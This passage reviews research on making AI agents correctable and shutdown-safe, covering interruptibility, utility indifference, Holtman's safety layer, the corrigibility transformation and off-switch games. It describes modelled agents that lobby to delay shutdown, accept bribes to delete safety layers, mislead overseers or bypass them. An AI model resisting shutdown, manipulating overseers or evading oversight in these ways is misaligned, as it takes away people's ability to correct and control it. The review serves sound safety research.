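In all of this work, the agent has to learn the right values. An agent that has learned them can still behave badly after an override, because it resumes in a situation it did not create. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a simulated drone flying among ten moving aircraft. The drone's sensors work intermittently, so its neural network has to remember where the other aircraft were. The overseer is a remote pilot or a safety system that takes over the steering for a second or two. The paper extends the Modified-Action model to an agent that cannot see the full state,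 and sets θ to 1.

Each scenario ran twice, with and without an override, so any difference came from the override. With a standard network, in 15% of the pairs the drone collided after regaining control but did not collide in the uninterrupted flight. It failed 23% of the missions in a way that it did not when uninterrupted. Unbroken overrides did the most harm. In a separate test, one 20-step override caused about 48% of missions to fail, while three 10-step overrides, which took more time in total, caused about 35% to fail.

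An override moves the aircraft and disturbs its memory. To separate the two effects, Conrad and colleagues copied the interrupted drone's memory into its uninterrupted twin, which raised collisions by 4.6%. Erasing the memory when the drone regained control made collisions more frequent because it also removed useful information. Giving the network inputs that showed what it had proposed and whether somebody had replaced its last action worked much better, reducing collisions by up to 74% and lost missions by up to 69%. With a human operator, the share of lost missions fell from about 65% to between 21% and 25%. That test used one operator and 40 flights per design, and the main simulation was two-dimensional, so the exact figures are unlikely to carry over to real aircraft.

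Conrad and colleagues trained these drones with a policy-gradient method, and their handling of overrides in training only partly achieves the indifference that Q-learning has. The policy does not learn directly from steps at which the supervisor was steering, but the part of the network that predicts future reward does. An action that leads to an override that reduces reward can therefore lose credit, much as in Empirical Sarsa. The training overrides came at random times that the drone could not influence, so they gave it no incentive to avoid them. Overrides triggered by the drone's own conduct, which appeared only in the evaluation, could create such an incentive if developers used them in training.

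The drone results also suggest that a network needs information about overrides to recover well from them, but an agent with a motive to avoid its overseer could use the same information to learn when the overseer steps in.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead rewrites an agent's goal so that the agent accepts updates. In a test based on the off-switch world, agents with the rewritten goal mostly behaved as intended, while agents with ordinary goals almost never did. In a coding task, a language model that was told its goal was the rewritten one did not try to avoid shutdown in order to cheat. The next section examines such changes to the goal, which began with Armstrong's earlier idea of compensating the agent for interruptions.

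### Overrides that carry information

Safe interruptibility assumes that the reward function is correct, so the agent has nothing to learn from being stopped. The example of rain in the warehouse fits this assumption, but a robot that heads for a cliff because its reward function is wrong does not. If that robot is safely interruptible, it will head for the cliff again whenever the overseer releases it, so the overseer must stop it every time.

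Some robotics researchers therefore do the opposite and train robots to avoid interventions. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show how much the result depends on the overseer's rule for intervening. Only the best policy avoids all interventions if the overseer stops the robot at every departure from the best action, but many policies, including useless ones, avoid them if the overseer objects to only one action in one state. In their example, the overseer stops a simulated lander that descends too fast near the ground, and a lander trained only to avoid being stopped learns never to land. Their method also keeps the new policy close to an earlier one that already contained some information about the task, and a lander trained this way does land. However, their overseer's rule is fixed and the robot cannot tamper with it, whereas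 in the off-switch world, penalizing every intervention would give the agent another reason to press the button.

Even with a correct reward function, an overseer may want the agent to take some interruptions into account. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that is switched off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. It should not resist, but it should put down what it is carrying at 1:55. A safely interruptible robot has no reason to put anything down, because it acts as if it will not be switched off. For the same reason, it would not repair or report a broken stop button, which the 2015 description of corrigibility also required. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

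## Making the agent indifferent to being stopped

Safe interruptibility changes how an agent learns from overrides, while an older proposal, utility indifference, changes the agent's reward so that it loses nothing by being stopped. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduces the idea with an example in which a person keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the slightest hint of defection. The threat alone achieves little, because it gives a capable system a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. A system indifferent to the explosion would have no such reason.

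### Paying for the lost future

Suppose the simple worker receives a one-off payment B when its overseer shuts it down. Its value satisfies

V = r + γ[(1 − p)V + pB].

If B equals V, the bracket equals V for any p. The equation becomes V = r + γV, so V = r/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, B must therefore be 100r. The worker then values its run at 100r whether p is 0, 1% or 50%, so it would give up nothing to change p.

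A fixed payment stops working when the agent's prospects change. If the worker upgrades its tools and earns 1.2r per step, a run is worth 120r and a payment of 100r no longer covers the loss. The payment therefore has to depend on the state:

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [(1 − p)V(s′) + pB(s′)] }.

Let V_N(s′) be the value of state s′ to an agent that nobody can shut down, and set B(s′) = V_N(s′). Then V = V_N solves the equation, because the bracket reduces to V_N(s′) and p drops out. This holds even if p depends on the agent's actions, so the agent gains nothing by influencing p.

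After a correction, the agent continues to collect rewards under its new objective, so the compensating reward needs a second term. If those later rewards are worth V_S(s′), the compensating reward is V_N(s′) − V_S(s′). The first term removes the agent's reason to avoid the correction, and subtracting the second removes its reason to seek it.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates this with a robot at a concert. The robot first works at the door, where it gives wristbands to guests who look old enough to drink. Humans check a random 1% of guests, and the robot loses a point for each mistake they find. It later works at the bar and gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. If the robot maximises its total points, it gives everybody a wristband and expects 0.99 points per guest, compared with about 0.5 if it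 judges ages as well as it can. If its objective switches from the first job to the second, with a reward adjustment that cancels the points it expects from the bar, it judges ages properly at the door and still serves drinks afterwards.

### Paying too little or too much

The table shows how errors in the payment affect the simple worker with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, assuming the worker can interfere with the button without missing any work.

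| Payment at shutdown | Value of the run | Most the worker would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.25r | 49.75r to remove the risk |
| 90r | 95.03r | 4.97r to remove the risk |
| 100r | 100r | Nothing |
| 110r | 104.97r | 4.93r to make shutdown certain after this step |
| 200r | 149.75r | 49.25r to make shutdown certain after this step |

Small errors in the compensating reward are harmless if the agent has to give up enough reward to interfere with the button. A worker that has to skip a whole step's work to interfere leaves the button alone for any compensating reward between about 98r and 102r. As Soares and colleagues point out, the compensating reward has to be more accurate when the agent gives up less to interfere. A value accurate enough for a less capable agent may therefore be too inaccurate for a more capable one.

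*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates both kinds of error in a toy model of a car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to end petrol production. After the press, it loses 2 for each petrol car. At each step it can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby people to press the button earlier or later. With these rewards, it lobbies for delay. When the reward for electric cars after the press is raised to 2, the lobbying stops, and at 2.5 the agent lobbies for an earlier press. The designer would have to find the reward that stops the lobbying before starting the agent, because an agent that expected people to set the reward later could lobby them about that too.

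Rewarding an agent too much for being stopped can be more dangerous than rewarding it too little. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that wants its shutdown button pressed but can't reach it might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, nevertheless propose AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that such systems would avoid some dangerous incentives and act as tripwires for dangerous capabilities, and that their proposal can overcome the problem of agents manipulating humans into shutting them down.

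### Planning as if nobody will press the button

An agent given the right compensatory reward behaves exactly like one that believes shutdown is impossible. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this "effective disbelief" with a bet on a coin toss. Someone whose reward is fixed whenever the coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't change their reward. Someone certain that the coin will land tails would bet the same way.

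The agent therefore plans poorly whenever shutdown is likely. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown per step, the payment leads the simple worker to upgrade its tools, which lowers its expected discounted output from 5.26 to 5.12. Holtman's corrected factory agent spends the last step before the button is pressed improving a petrol line it will never use, even though it can predict exactly when the press will come.

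The payment also removes the deterrent effect of shutdown. An agent that receives 100r when it is shut down loses nothing by being shut down, so it takes even the smallest gain from misconduct. But it also would not give up anything to hide the misconduct from an overseer whose only response is to shut it down. Indifference therefore suits an overseer who wants to see problems and fix them, but not one who relies on the threat of shutdown.

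### Broken switches, subagents and bad news

*Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, says the agent should be indifferent to whether its off switch is pressed and should also want to keep the switch working, even if it can modify itself. The compensating reward that makes the agent indifferent gives it no reason to keep the switch working.

Soares and colleagues prove that an indifferent agent will not make any sacrifice, however small, to keep its subagents stoppable. Take the agent that writes control software for heavy machinery. Careful software obeys a stop command, while quick software ignores it but gets slightly more done:

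| Software | Ordinary value V_N | Value after a press V_S | Payment V_N − V_S | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Quick | 101 | −1,000 | 1,101 | 101 |

The agent chooses the quick software. Its designers tried to discourage unstoppable machinery with a penalty of 1,000, but the compensation cancels it. A larger penalty would only increase the compensation to match.

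Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the agent also has no incentive to protect the compensatory reward, since deleting it would not change the agent's expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new objective, which would make the arrangement more stable.

How the designer calculates the compensating reward also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version that gives the agent the reward it would expect to receive from the moment it reaches its button's location. This does not always remove the agent's incentive to go around that location or to become an agent without a button. In one example, the agent accepts shutdown only because the detour would slightly reduce its reward.

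In the 2015 version, the agent's compensation for a button press is its average ordinary utility over the cases in which the button isn't pressed. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it first builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The average over unpressed cases rises to 10, and the agent receives this amount on tails too, so it builds the device. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit in advance to acting destructively after bad luck, so that people would press the button for it.

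The state-by-state compensation B(s′) avoids this. Once the coin has landed tails, an agent that kept running would get no reward, so the compensation is zero and the arm brings no benefit. Holtman's correction works this way. However, it still compensates the agent for damage done by unstoppable machinery.

### Causal indifference

Carey and Everitt describe a repair called causal indifference, which they trace to work by Jessica Taylor in 2016. The agent considers two worlds, one in which something outside its control sets the button to "not pressed" and one in which the same thing sets it to "pressed". It chooses the policy with the highest

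E[U_N | do(not pressed)] + E[U_S | do(pressed)],

where "do" means that the agent's own actions have no influence on the button. There is no refund, so careful software now scores 100 + 0 = 100 and quick software 101 − 1,000 = −899. The arm brings no benefit either, because fixing the button has no effect on the coin.

The agent prepares for a press without trying to influence it. The relative weight of the two terms acts as a fixed forecast of shutdown, much as the common scale does in Thornley's Neutrality+. If the two terms have equal weight, the agent will give up one unit of ordinary value for one unit of orderly shutdown, even if the real chance of a press is one in a million. The 2015 paper left open how much useful work an agent should give up to stay stoppable. Here the weight determines that amount, but somebody still has to choose the weight.

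Armstrong and O'Rourke use a related idea to make the agent's objective depend on real events. They look for events that the agent can neither influence nor distinguish from the ones that matter. In the concert example, these are random checks by human staff. A drink sale counts toward the robot's objective only if a human has checked the guest, as a gain if the guest is old enough to drink and a loss otherwise. Handing out wristbands cannot change a guest's age or the chance of a check, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough.

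### Holtman's safety layer

Most of these models place the agent's objective outside the world, where nothing can change it. Holtman argues that this is partly why the 2015 agent has no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour. In Holtman's model, the reward function is part of the world state, so accidents, attackers or the agent itself can change it. When the button is pressed, the safety layer adds V_N − V_S to the agent's reward, calculated from the state at that moment.

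The payment equals V_N minus what an agent with an intact shutdown objective would earn after the press. Suppose V_N is 100 and an intact agent would earn 40, so the payment is 60 and the total is 100. If the agent had earlier damaged its shutdown objective, it might act so badly after the press that it earned only 10, measured by the original shutdown objective. The payment would still be 60, so the total would fall to 70. The agent therefore protects its shutdown objective, provided there is some chance of a press.

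This reasoning does not cover equipment. If a broken machine would limit even an intact agent to 10, the payment rises to 90 and the agent loses nothing. In one simulation, the factory was going to lose its ability to build electric cars, which it would need after the press. The agent could have prevented this by giving up one car, but did not. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 for any state before the press in which an agent with the shutdown objective could not reach a minimum value. With this penalty, the agent gave up the car. It also built a second petrol line that obeyed stop signals, whereas before it had been indifferent between that line and an equally expensive one that ignored them.

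In simulations without the extra equipment, the corrected agent never lobbied at any lobbying power tested. The uncorrected agent delayed the button press, and with enough power prevented it for the whole 25-step run. Holtman also proves that, under three conditions, the corrected agent acts like an ordinary agent before the press and like an agent with the shutdown objective afterwards. The conditions are that the agent always preserves its reward function, that rewards do not depend on which reward function it has, and that the rest of the world does not respond to which one it has. The proofs and simulations use a perfect planner that does not have to learn, but Holtman argues that the layer also works for a learning agent with a sufficiently consistent world model.

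Holtman claims that the agent satisfies all five of the 2015 conditions, but the proof alone doesn't establish some of them. The agent would press or disable the button if doing so raised the factory's output by 1% for one step, though it left the button alone when doing so lowered output by 1%. The hardware must therefore ensure that interfering with the button reduces output, for example by having the agent stop whenever signed messages from a control centre cease to arrive. The penalties also don't discourage the agent from creating an unstoppable subagent that makes only petrol engines, because they count finished petrol cars. Here Holtman relies on the expectation that an agent will usually want to keep control of its subagents for its own purposes.

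An attacker can also bribe the agent to remove the safety layer. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts to lobby. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. But Holtman warns that a penalty this large could lead an agent to spend heavily on protection against giant meteorites, or to pay small ransoms whenever somebody makes a barely credible threat to alter its reward function.

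Counterfactual planning, a later approach by the same author, builds the disbelief into the agent's planning. The agent learns from the real world but plans in a model that the designer has deliberately made different from it. In the simplest case, the planning model has no working stop button. The simple worker would then plan with p = 0 and value its run at 100r, without any compensating reward. In another design, people use a terminal to update the reward function while the agent runs, and the agent has no direct incentive to influence their updates. Such a planner also has no reason to maintain a button that is missing from its model, unless the designer adds an incentive to do so.

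### Is this corrigibility?

In an online discussion, other researchers disputed Holtman's claim that the layer makes arbitrarily advanced agents corrigible. They objected that the proofs assume a known environment with a clearly identifiable "button pressed" event. Nobody knows how to pick out such an event reliably in the world model of a very advanced learning system, or how to make the system distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. They also argued that indifference to a button is necessary for corrigibility but far from sufficient. A fully corrigible agent would defer to people because it recognised that its motives might be flawed.

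The author answered that the paper claims only that a list of formal properties holds under stated conditions, and that no mathematics can guarantee perfect safety in every possible world. The agent was deliberately designed to stop at any press of the button, even one caused by a rock, because an unnecessary stop is better than relying on a classifier to recognise real emergencies.

This handles rocks well, but it does not help if somebody presses the button and the signal fails to arrive. The paper explicitly assumes that the agent's sensors work as described. Its revised introduction also reports a later finding that an agent can satisfy every condition on the list and still be less corrigible than one would like, so "indifference to the button" is a more accurate name than "corrigibility" for what Holtman proved.

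### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation*, from October 2025, starts by giving the agent a free way to refuse. Every action comes in two versions, one that accepts any update arriving through proper channels and one that rejects it. Shutdown counts as a kind of update. An agent that can refuse for free has no reason to spend anything on unplugging its off switch. The designer then builds a new goal in two steps:

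1. Estimate Q(s, a₀), the long-run value of each action under the original goal if the agent rejects updates while taking it.
2. Reward the agent immediately with Q(s, a₀), whichever version it chose, plus a small bonus δ if it chose to accept. The new goal has a discount factor of 0, so later rewards don't count.

For example, suppose a task is worth 100, unplugging the switch costs 10, the overseer is certain to request a stop, and δ is 1:

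| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject requests | 100 | 100 |
| Do the task, accept requests | 0 | 101 |
| Unplug first, reject requests | 90 | 90 |
| Unplug first, accept requests | 90 | 91 |

Under the new goal, the agent still does the task, but it accepts a request to stop, which it would refuse under the original goal. It still plans far ahead, because each immediate reward includes an estimate of long-run reward. It has no reason to seek updates, since it receives the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not one arrives.

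The paper proves that an agent with the new goal accepts updates without avoiding them, and that until an update arrives it performs as well as it would have under the original goal. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on preventing updates for its own sake, that the world does not respond differently depending on the agent's goal, and that the agent can't disrupt the update channel without losing some utility. For subagents, the agent must also be able to reject updates to everything it creates, and the designer needs a list of all the actions that create agents that don't accept updates in this way. The paper describes this part as more stylised. The transformed agent also has the same planning problem as an agent under utility indifference, because it values every action as though it will reject all updates.

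In the first test, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach its goal, and each tile had a 90% chance of shutting it down. One shutdown was legitimate and the other was not, and the agent could disable either. After training, agents with the transformed goal accepted legitimate shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs in the two environments where it could occur, about as often as the signal was sent. No other method exceeded 10%. When legitimate shutdown could not occur, the transformed agents always reached the goal. Agents that had no option to refuse never exceeded 2%, which supports giving agents that option.

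The second test involved picking fruit. An agent that picked unripe fruit under supervision usually received an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. Transformed agents accepted updates in 95% to 98% of runs. Agents that could not refuse learned to avoid the supervised fruit. Agents given a large reward for each update accepted 96% of updates when fruit was plentiful and 74% when it was scarce. They often ignored ripe fruit beside them to look for supervised fruit, as one would expect when the reward for updates is too large. The agents were small neural networks in grid worlds, and the designers had built the option to refuse without penalty into the environment. A developer would have to create an equally reliable option for an agent that can act on the internet.

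### Obeying a stop and leaving people in control

An agent can obey every request to stop and still decide, by what it tells people, whether they make one. Carey and Everitt therefore define three properties in terms of how the agent's behaviour affects the human:

- **Shutdown instructability.** The agent always stops on request, ensures that the human is vigilant, and is cautious, in the senses the first section gave. A weak version requires obedience only in situations that can actually arise under the agent's policy.
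- **Shutdown alignment.** The agent always stops when the information available to the human favours stopping, whether or not the human asks.
- **Non-obstruction.** For a given range of changes in the human's values and requests, the human is at least as well off with the agent as if it had shut down.

Every shutdown instructable agent is shutdown aligned, but the converse needs extra conditions. A cautious, aligned agent is weakly instructable if it doesn't always stop, controls its own shutdown, and is uncertain enough about the human's values. Such an agent has to let the human give an informed instruction and then follow it, because it has no other way to determine when to stop.

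The chatbot example shows the difference. One version of the chatbot manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what the user wants, and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It is shutdown aligned because it stops whenever it should. But if the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot gives an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent avoids this kind of failure under every change in values and behaviour that preserves the human's vigilance if and only if the agent is obedient and ensures vigilance.

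They also prove which methods have these properties, and under what conditions:

| Method | Property | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Weak shutdown instructability | The agent's ordinary plans keep the human vigilant and leave the agent able to stop; a request is always possible but never certain; stopping does no harm on average |
| Causal indifference | Shutdown instructability | The agent's best plan keeps the human vigilant and is cautious; some obedient policy exists |
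| Learning the human's values | Shutdown alignment | The agent knows those values and what the human has observed, and controls its own shutdown; the human never asks for an unnecessary stop |
| Constrained optimisation | Shutdown instructability | Some policy meets all three requirements, and the designer can state them exactly |

Both kinds of indifference rely on the human staying vigilant. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, a person wants the agent to stop half of the time and makes the right request unless misled. The agent's ordinary objective gives it a small reward for misleading the person, who may then fail to ask it to stop. Both kinds of indifferent agent mislead the person and then obey whatever request comes. The person's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the agent had stopped. Indifference removes the agent's motive to mislead people in order to avoid shutdown,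 but it leaves any other motive in place. The corrigibility transformation has the same limit. The paper that proposes it says that it secures only obedience, so the goal being transformed must already provide for vigilance and caution.

Constrained optimisation, Carey and Everitt's own proposal, maximises any chosen objective with obedience, vigilance and caution as strict constraints. It works by construction, but vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function. A designer who could write that function down could have the agent maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits in front of the human, or penalising actions with large or irreversible effects. They expect some of these approximations to fall short because their theorem requires the agent to ensure vigilance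 with probability 1.

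## Deferring to an overseer who may know better

An indifferent agent has no reason either to resist an overseer or to want one. An agent that is unsure what its overseer wants can have a reason to want oversight, because an intervention is evidence about what the overseer wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this idea to a single decision.

### The off-switch game

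The agent has one action in mind, which is worth U to the overseer. U can be negative. The overseer knows U but cannot write down the preferences behind it, and the agent has only a probability distribution for it. The agent moves first and has three options:

- **Act** at once, bypassing the overseer. This is worth U.
- **Switch itself off.** This is worth 0.
- **Defer.** The agent announces the action and waits, and the overseer either lets it go ahead (U) or switches the agent off (0).

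The agent's payoff is the overseer's payoff, so it wants U to be high even though it doesn't know U.

Without an overseer, the agent would act if the expected value of U were positive and switch itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). A rational overseer allows the action exactly when U is positive. Deferring therefore yields max(U, 0) in every case, and the gain from deferring is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

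This is never negative, because max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. It is positive whenever the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative. For the same reason, free information never hurts a decision maker.

Suppose the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 2. Then

E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ) = 0.69 + 0.70 = 1.40,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. Acting at once is worth 1, so the agent gains 0.40 by leaving its off switch alone.

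The agent gains from deferring only because the overseer's decision is linked to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the overseer with lightning, which may also switch an agent off, but regardless of U. In the example, deferring to a coin toss would be worth 0.5, so the agent would act instead. Like lightning, the simple worker's overseer shut it down at random.

### Overseers who make mistakes

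Real overseers fall somewhere between always deciding correctly and deciding at random. Suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision with a fixed probability e. An overseer who was always wrong would stop every good action and allow every bad one, which is worth 1 − 1.40 = −0.40 on average. Deferring is then worth 1.40(1 − e) − 0.40e, which is less than the value of 1 from acting without deferring when e exceeds about 22%.

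The tolerable error rate depends heavily on how unsure the agent is. For a mean of 1:

| Standard deviation of U | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.004 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1.08 | 7% |
| 2 | 1.40 | 22% |
| 4 | 2.15 | 35% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler has poor judgement, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

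They also model an overseer who errs mostly when little is at stake. This overseer allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β = 0 gives a perfect judge and a very large β a coin toss. For a normal belief they prove that

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here C is the event that the overseer reverses what the agent would have done alone. The second term is the loss those reversals would cause if they were random. The first term is larger when the agent is less sure and when the overseer's decision responds more strongly to U. Setting Δ to zero gives a break-even point of β = σ²/(2|μ|), which is 2 in the example, at which the overseer is wrong about 31% of the time. The agent can tolerate a higher error rate than the 22% above because these mistakes mostly concern actions that hardly matter.

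*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the normal belief and this pattern of mistakes, on the grounds that neither is typically realistic, and shows that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever the distributions. The pattern of mistakes matters in practice. If the most harmful proposals are also the hardest to understand, an overseer may be more likely to approve an action the worse it is. The first term is then negative, and the agent should never defer.

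### Calibrated uncertainty

An agent can also misjudge how uncertain it should be. Suppose the true spread of U is 2 and the overseer errs 5% of the time, so deferring is worth 1.31. An overconfident agent that estimates the spread at 0.5 would defer only if the overseer erred less than 0.4% of the time, so it acts alone and earns 1.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, each customer gives the agent a noisy estimate of U, and the agent does best when its uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian calculation. Making the agent more uncertain than that strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from.

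Uncertainty also shrinks as the agent learns. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) studies an agent that receives an order from its overseer at every step and learns from these orders what the overseer wants. According to Clark's summary, an agent that acts on an imperfect overseer's underlying preferences can do better than one that obeys each order literally. The loss from obeying is more noticeable when the agent has a good model of the overseer.

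In the off-switch game, the agent can learn about U only from the overseer's decision. If it could disable the switch, find out U without losing any payoff and then decide, it would get the full 1.40, compared with 1.31 from deferring to an overseer who errs 5% of the time. This limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, means that the incentive to defer depends on what the overseer knows that the agent cannot find out elsewhere. That advantage may shrink as agents become more capable.

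### When the agent's model is wrong

The proofs further assume that the agent's beliefs are built on a correct model of the overseer's payoff. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows what can happen when a programmer makes a mistake in that model. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game, in which a person and an agent share a reward that only the person knows.)

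The agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases the code contains a sign error, so the agent maximises 2 + 52θ instead. A faulty agent prefers the risky action for either value of θ, and nothing the human conveys about θ changes its choice. When θ is 1, that choice costs the human 50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is

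0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Letting the human ask for shutdown after the risky choice does not help, because the faulty agent sees no reason to comply. Three further versions of the game test possible remedies:

- **Hard-coded shutdown.** The human orders the safe action and then shutdown. A sound agent earns 1 and a faulty one is stopped at 0, for an average of 0.9.
- **Hard-coded shutdown with a way around the button.** The faulty agent takes the detour, because it expects some noise in the human's behaviour and can only be sure of avoiding shutdown by staying away from the button. The average is negative again.
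- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty agent now stops, but so does the sound one, and the human gets nothing.

These numbers are illustrative and don't show how common such errors are. The objection is still serious. People need an off switch mainly when something else has gone wrong, and the same error that makes an agent dangerous can remove its reason to obey. The paper therefore argues for shutdown that depends on one small, verified module rather than on a whole system of beliefs being right.

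*Should Robots be Obedient?* proposes catching some errors in the agent's model by having the agent obey every order for a fixed number of steps and then check how well the model predicts those orders. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* replies that an agent protected against some kinds of error remains incorrigible with respect to the others.

### When each side sees something different

An agent may avoid oversight even when the model is correct and the overseer is rational and shares the agent's goals. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when the agent knows something the overseer does not.

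In their example, a person wants to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The agent has obtained code for the job and sees whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
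| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks. The person refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2. The pair earns 1 on average.

The agent and the person can do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking, which earns 1 on average, and asks only about modern code. The person then knows that any question is about modern code and agrees only if they have version 2.0, which earns 2.5 on average. The average over both kinds of code is 1.75. No other pair of policies does as well, so the best agent bypasses the person half the time. If it also asked about legacy code, a person with version 1.0 could not tell which kind of code it wanted to run and would refuse code that works.

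If the agent could tell the person which code it had, they would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the agent could always ask. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the overseer doesn't, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the overseer knows.

One might expect agents to defer more as the overseer learns more, but between these extremes the opposite can happen:

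| Change | How often the agent asks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees the full version number instead of only its first digit | Falls from always to half the time | Rises from 1 to 1.33 |
| A bug-fixing agent can no longer tell "some" bugs from "many" | Falls from two thirds of the time to one third | Falls from 1.83 to 1.67 |

More communication can likewise make the agent ask more or less often. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the agent makes one of three possible observations. It always asks if it can send no information or if it has three possible messages, but with two messages the probability that it asks can be arbitrarily small. More information lets the agent and overseer run the code in new combinations of circumstances, and the best of these may require either more asking or less.

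When the agent and the overseer both play optimally, more information or communication never lowers their payoff, even if it makes the agent ask less often. This depends on the overseer understanding what a question implies. Garber and colleagues also consider an overseer who ignores the fact that the agent asked. Giving this overseer more information can lower the payoff, so even an agent with the right goals may have a reason to keep the overseer less informed.

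Garber and colleagues argue that an agent that bypasses its overseer for the overseer's own good may not be harmless, because the payoff in a model may not capture everything people want. In practice, the agent that runs legacy code without asking also looks from the outside like one that disregards the person. Nayebi, whose strictly ranked objectives the next section covers, proves an agent safe in this same game without relying on the agent's uncertainty.

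Asking carries no penalty in any of these games. In the normal example, a penalty above 0.40 would make the agent act alone.

### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) includes such costs and extends the interaction over many steps. At each step, a fixed, trained policy proposes an action. The agent in this game is a control layer on top of that policy, and it chooses whether to **play** or **ask**. At the same time, the overseer chooses whether to **trust** or **oversee**. If the agent asks and the overseer oversees, the overseer may substitute another action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

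The overseer cannot stop an agent that plays rather than asks. Overman and Bayati designed the model this way to isolate what would lead an agent to ask voluntarily.

Their first guarantee applies when the game is a Markov potential game. This means that a single function Φ of both players' policies tracks everyone's incentives. Whenever one player changes policy and the other does not, the change in that player's value equals the change in Φ:

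V_i(new) − V_i(old) = Φ(new) − Φ(old).

The overseer's value is therefore Φ plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's policy. The guarantee also needs an "ask-burden" assumption that this remainder does not fall when the agent plays instead of asking. This assumption rules out an overseer who benefits simply from being asked.

Suppose the agent gains 3 by switching from ask to play in some state. Then Φ rises by 3, and the overseer's value rises by 3 plus the change in the remainder. By assumption that change is not negative, so the overseer gains at least 3. If the overseer had instead valued the question itself at 5, for instance because it was a chance to learn about the system, the overseer would have lost 2 from the switch.

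The agent therefore cannot gain from more autonomy at the overseer's expense. This guarantee covers only switches from asking to playing, so an agent that already plays in a dangerous state might not start asking.

The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the two players the same reward. Overman and Bayati use a penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for each question and each decision to oversee. They prove that if a completely safe pair of policies exists, the safe pair with the lowest oversight penalty is stable, meaning neither player can reduce that penalty alone without giving up safety.

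In their first experiment, they trained a policy to cross a grid along dirt paths and then placed lava across those paths. The overseer could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, so each correction was a random safe move. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while the players' rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%.

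The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant has to use software tools on vague instructions, such as placing a first trade on an exchange without knowing the amount or whether to buy or sell. Two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters learned to play the agent and the overseer. Over ten training runs, they behaved as follows:

| | Agent asks | Overseer oversees |
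|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

These results show that two separate learners can coordinate when the reward reliably penalises danger. They do not show how people would behave as overseers, or how the system would cope with risks its designers had not marked. Overman and Bayati leave tests with human overseers to future work.

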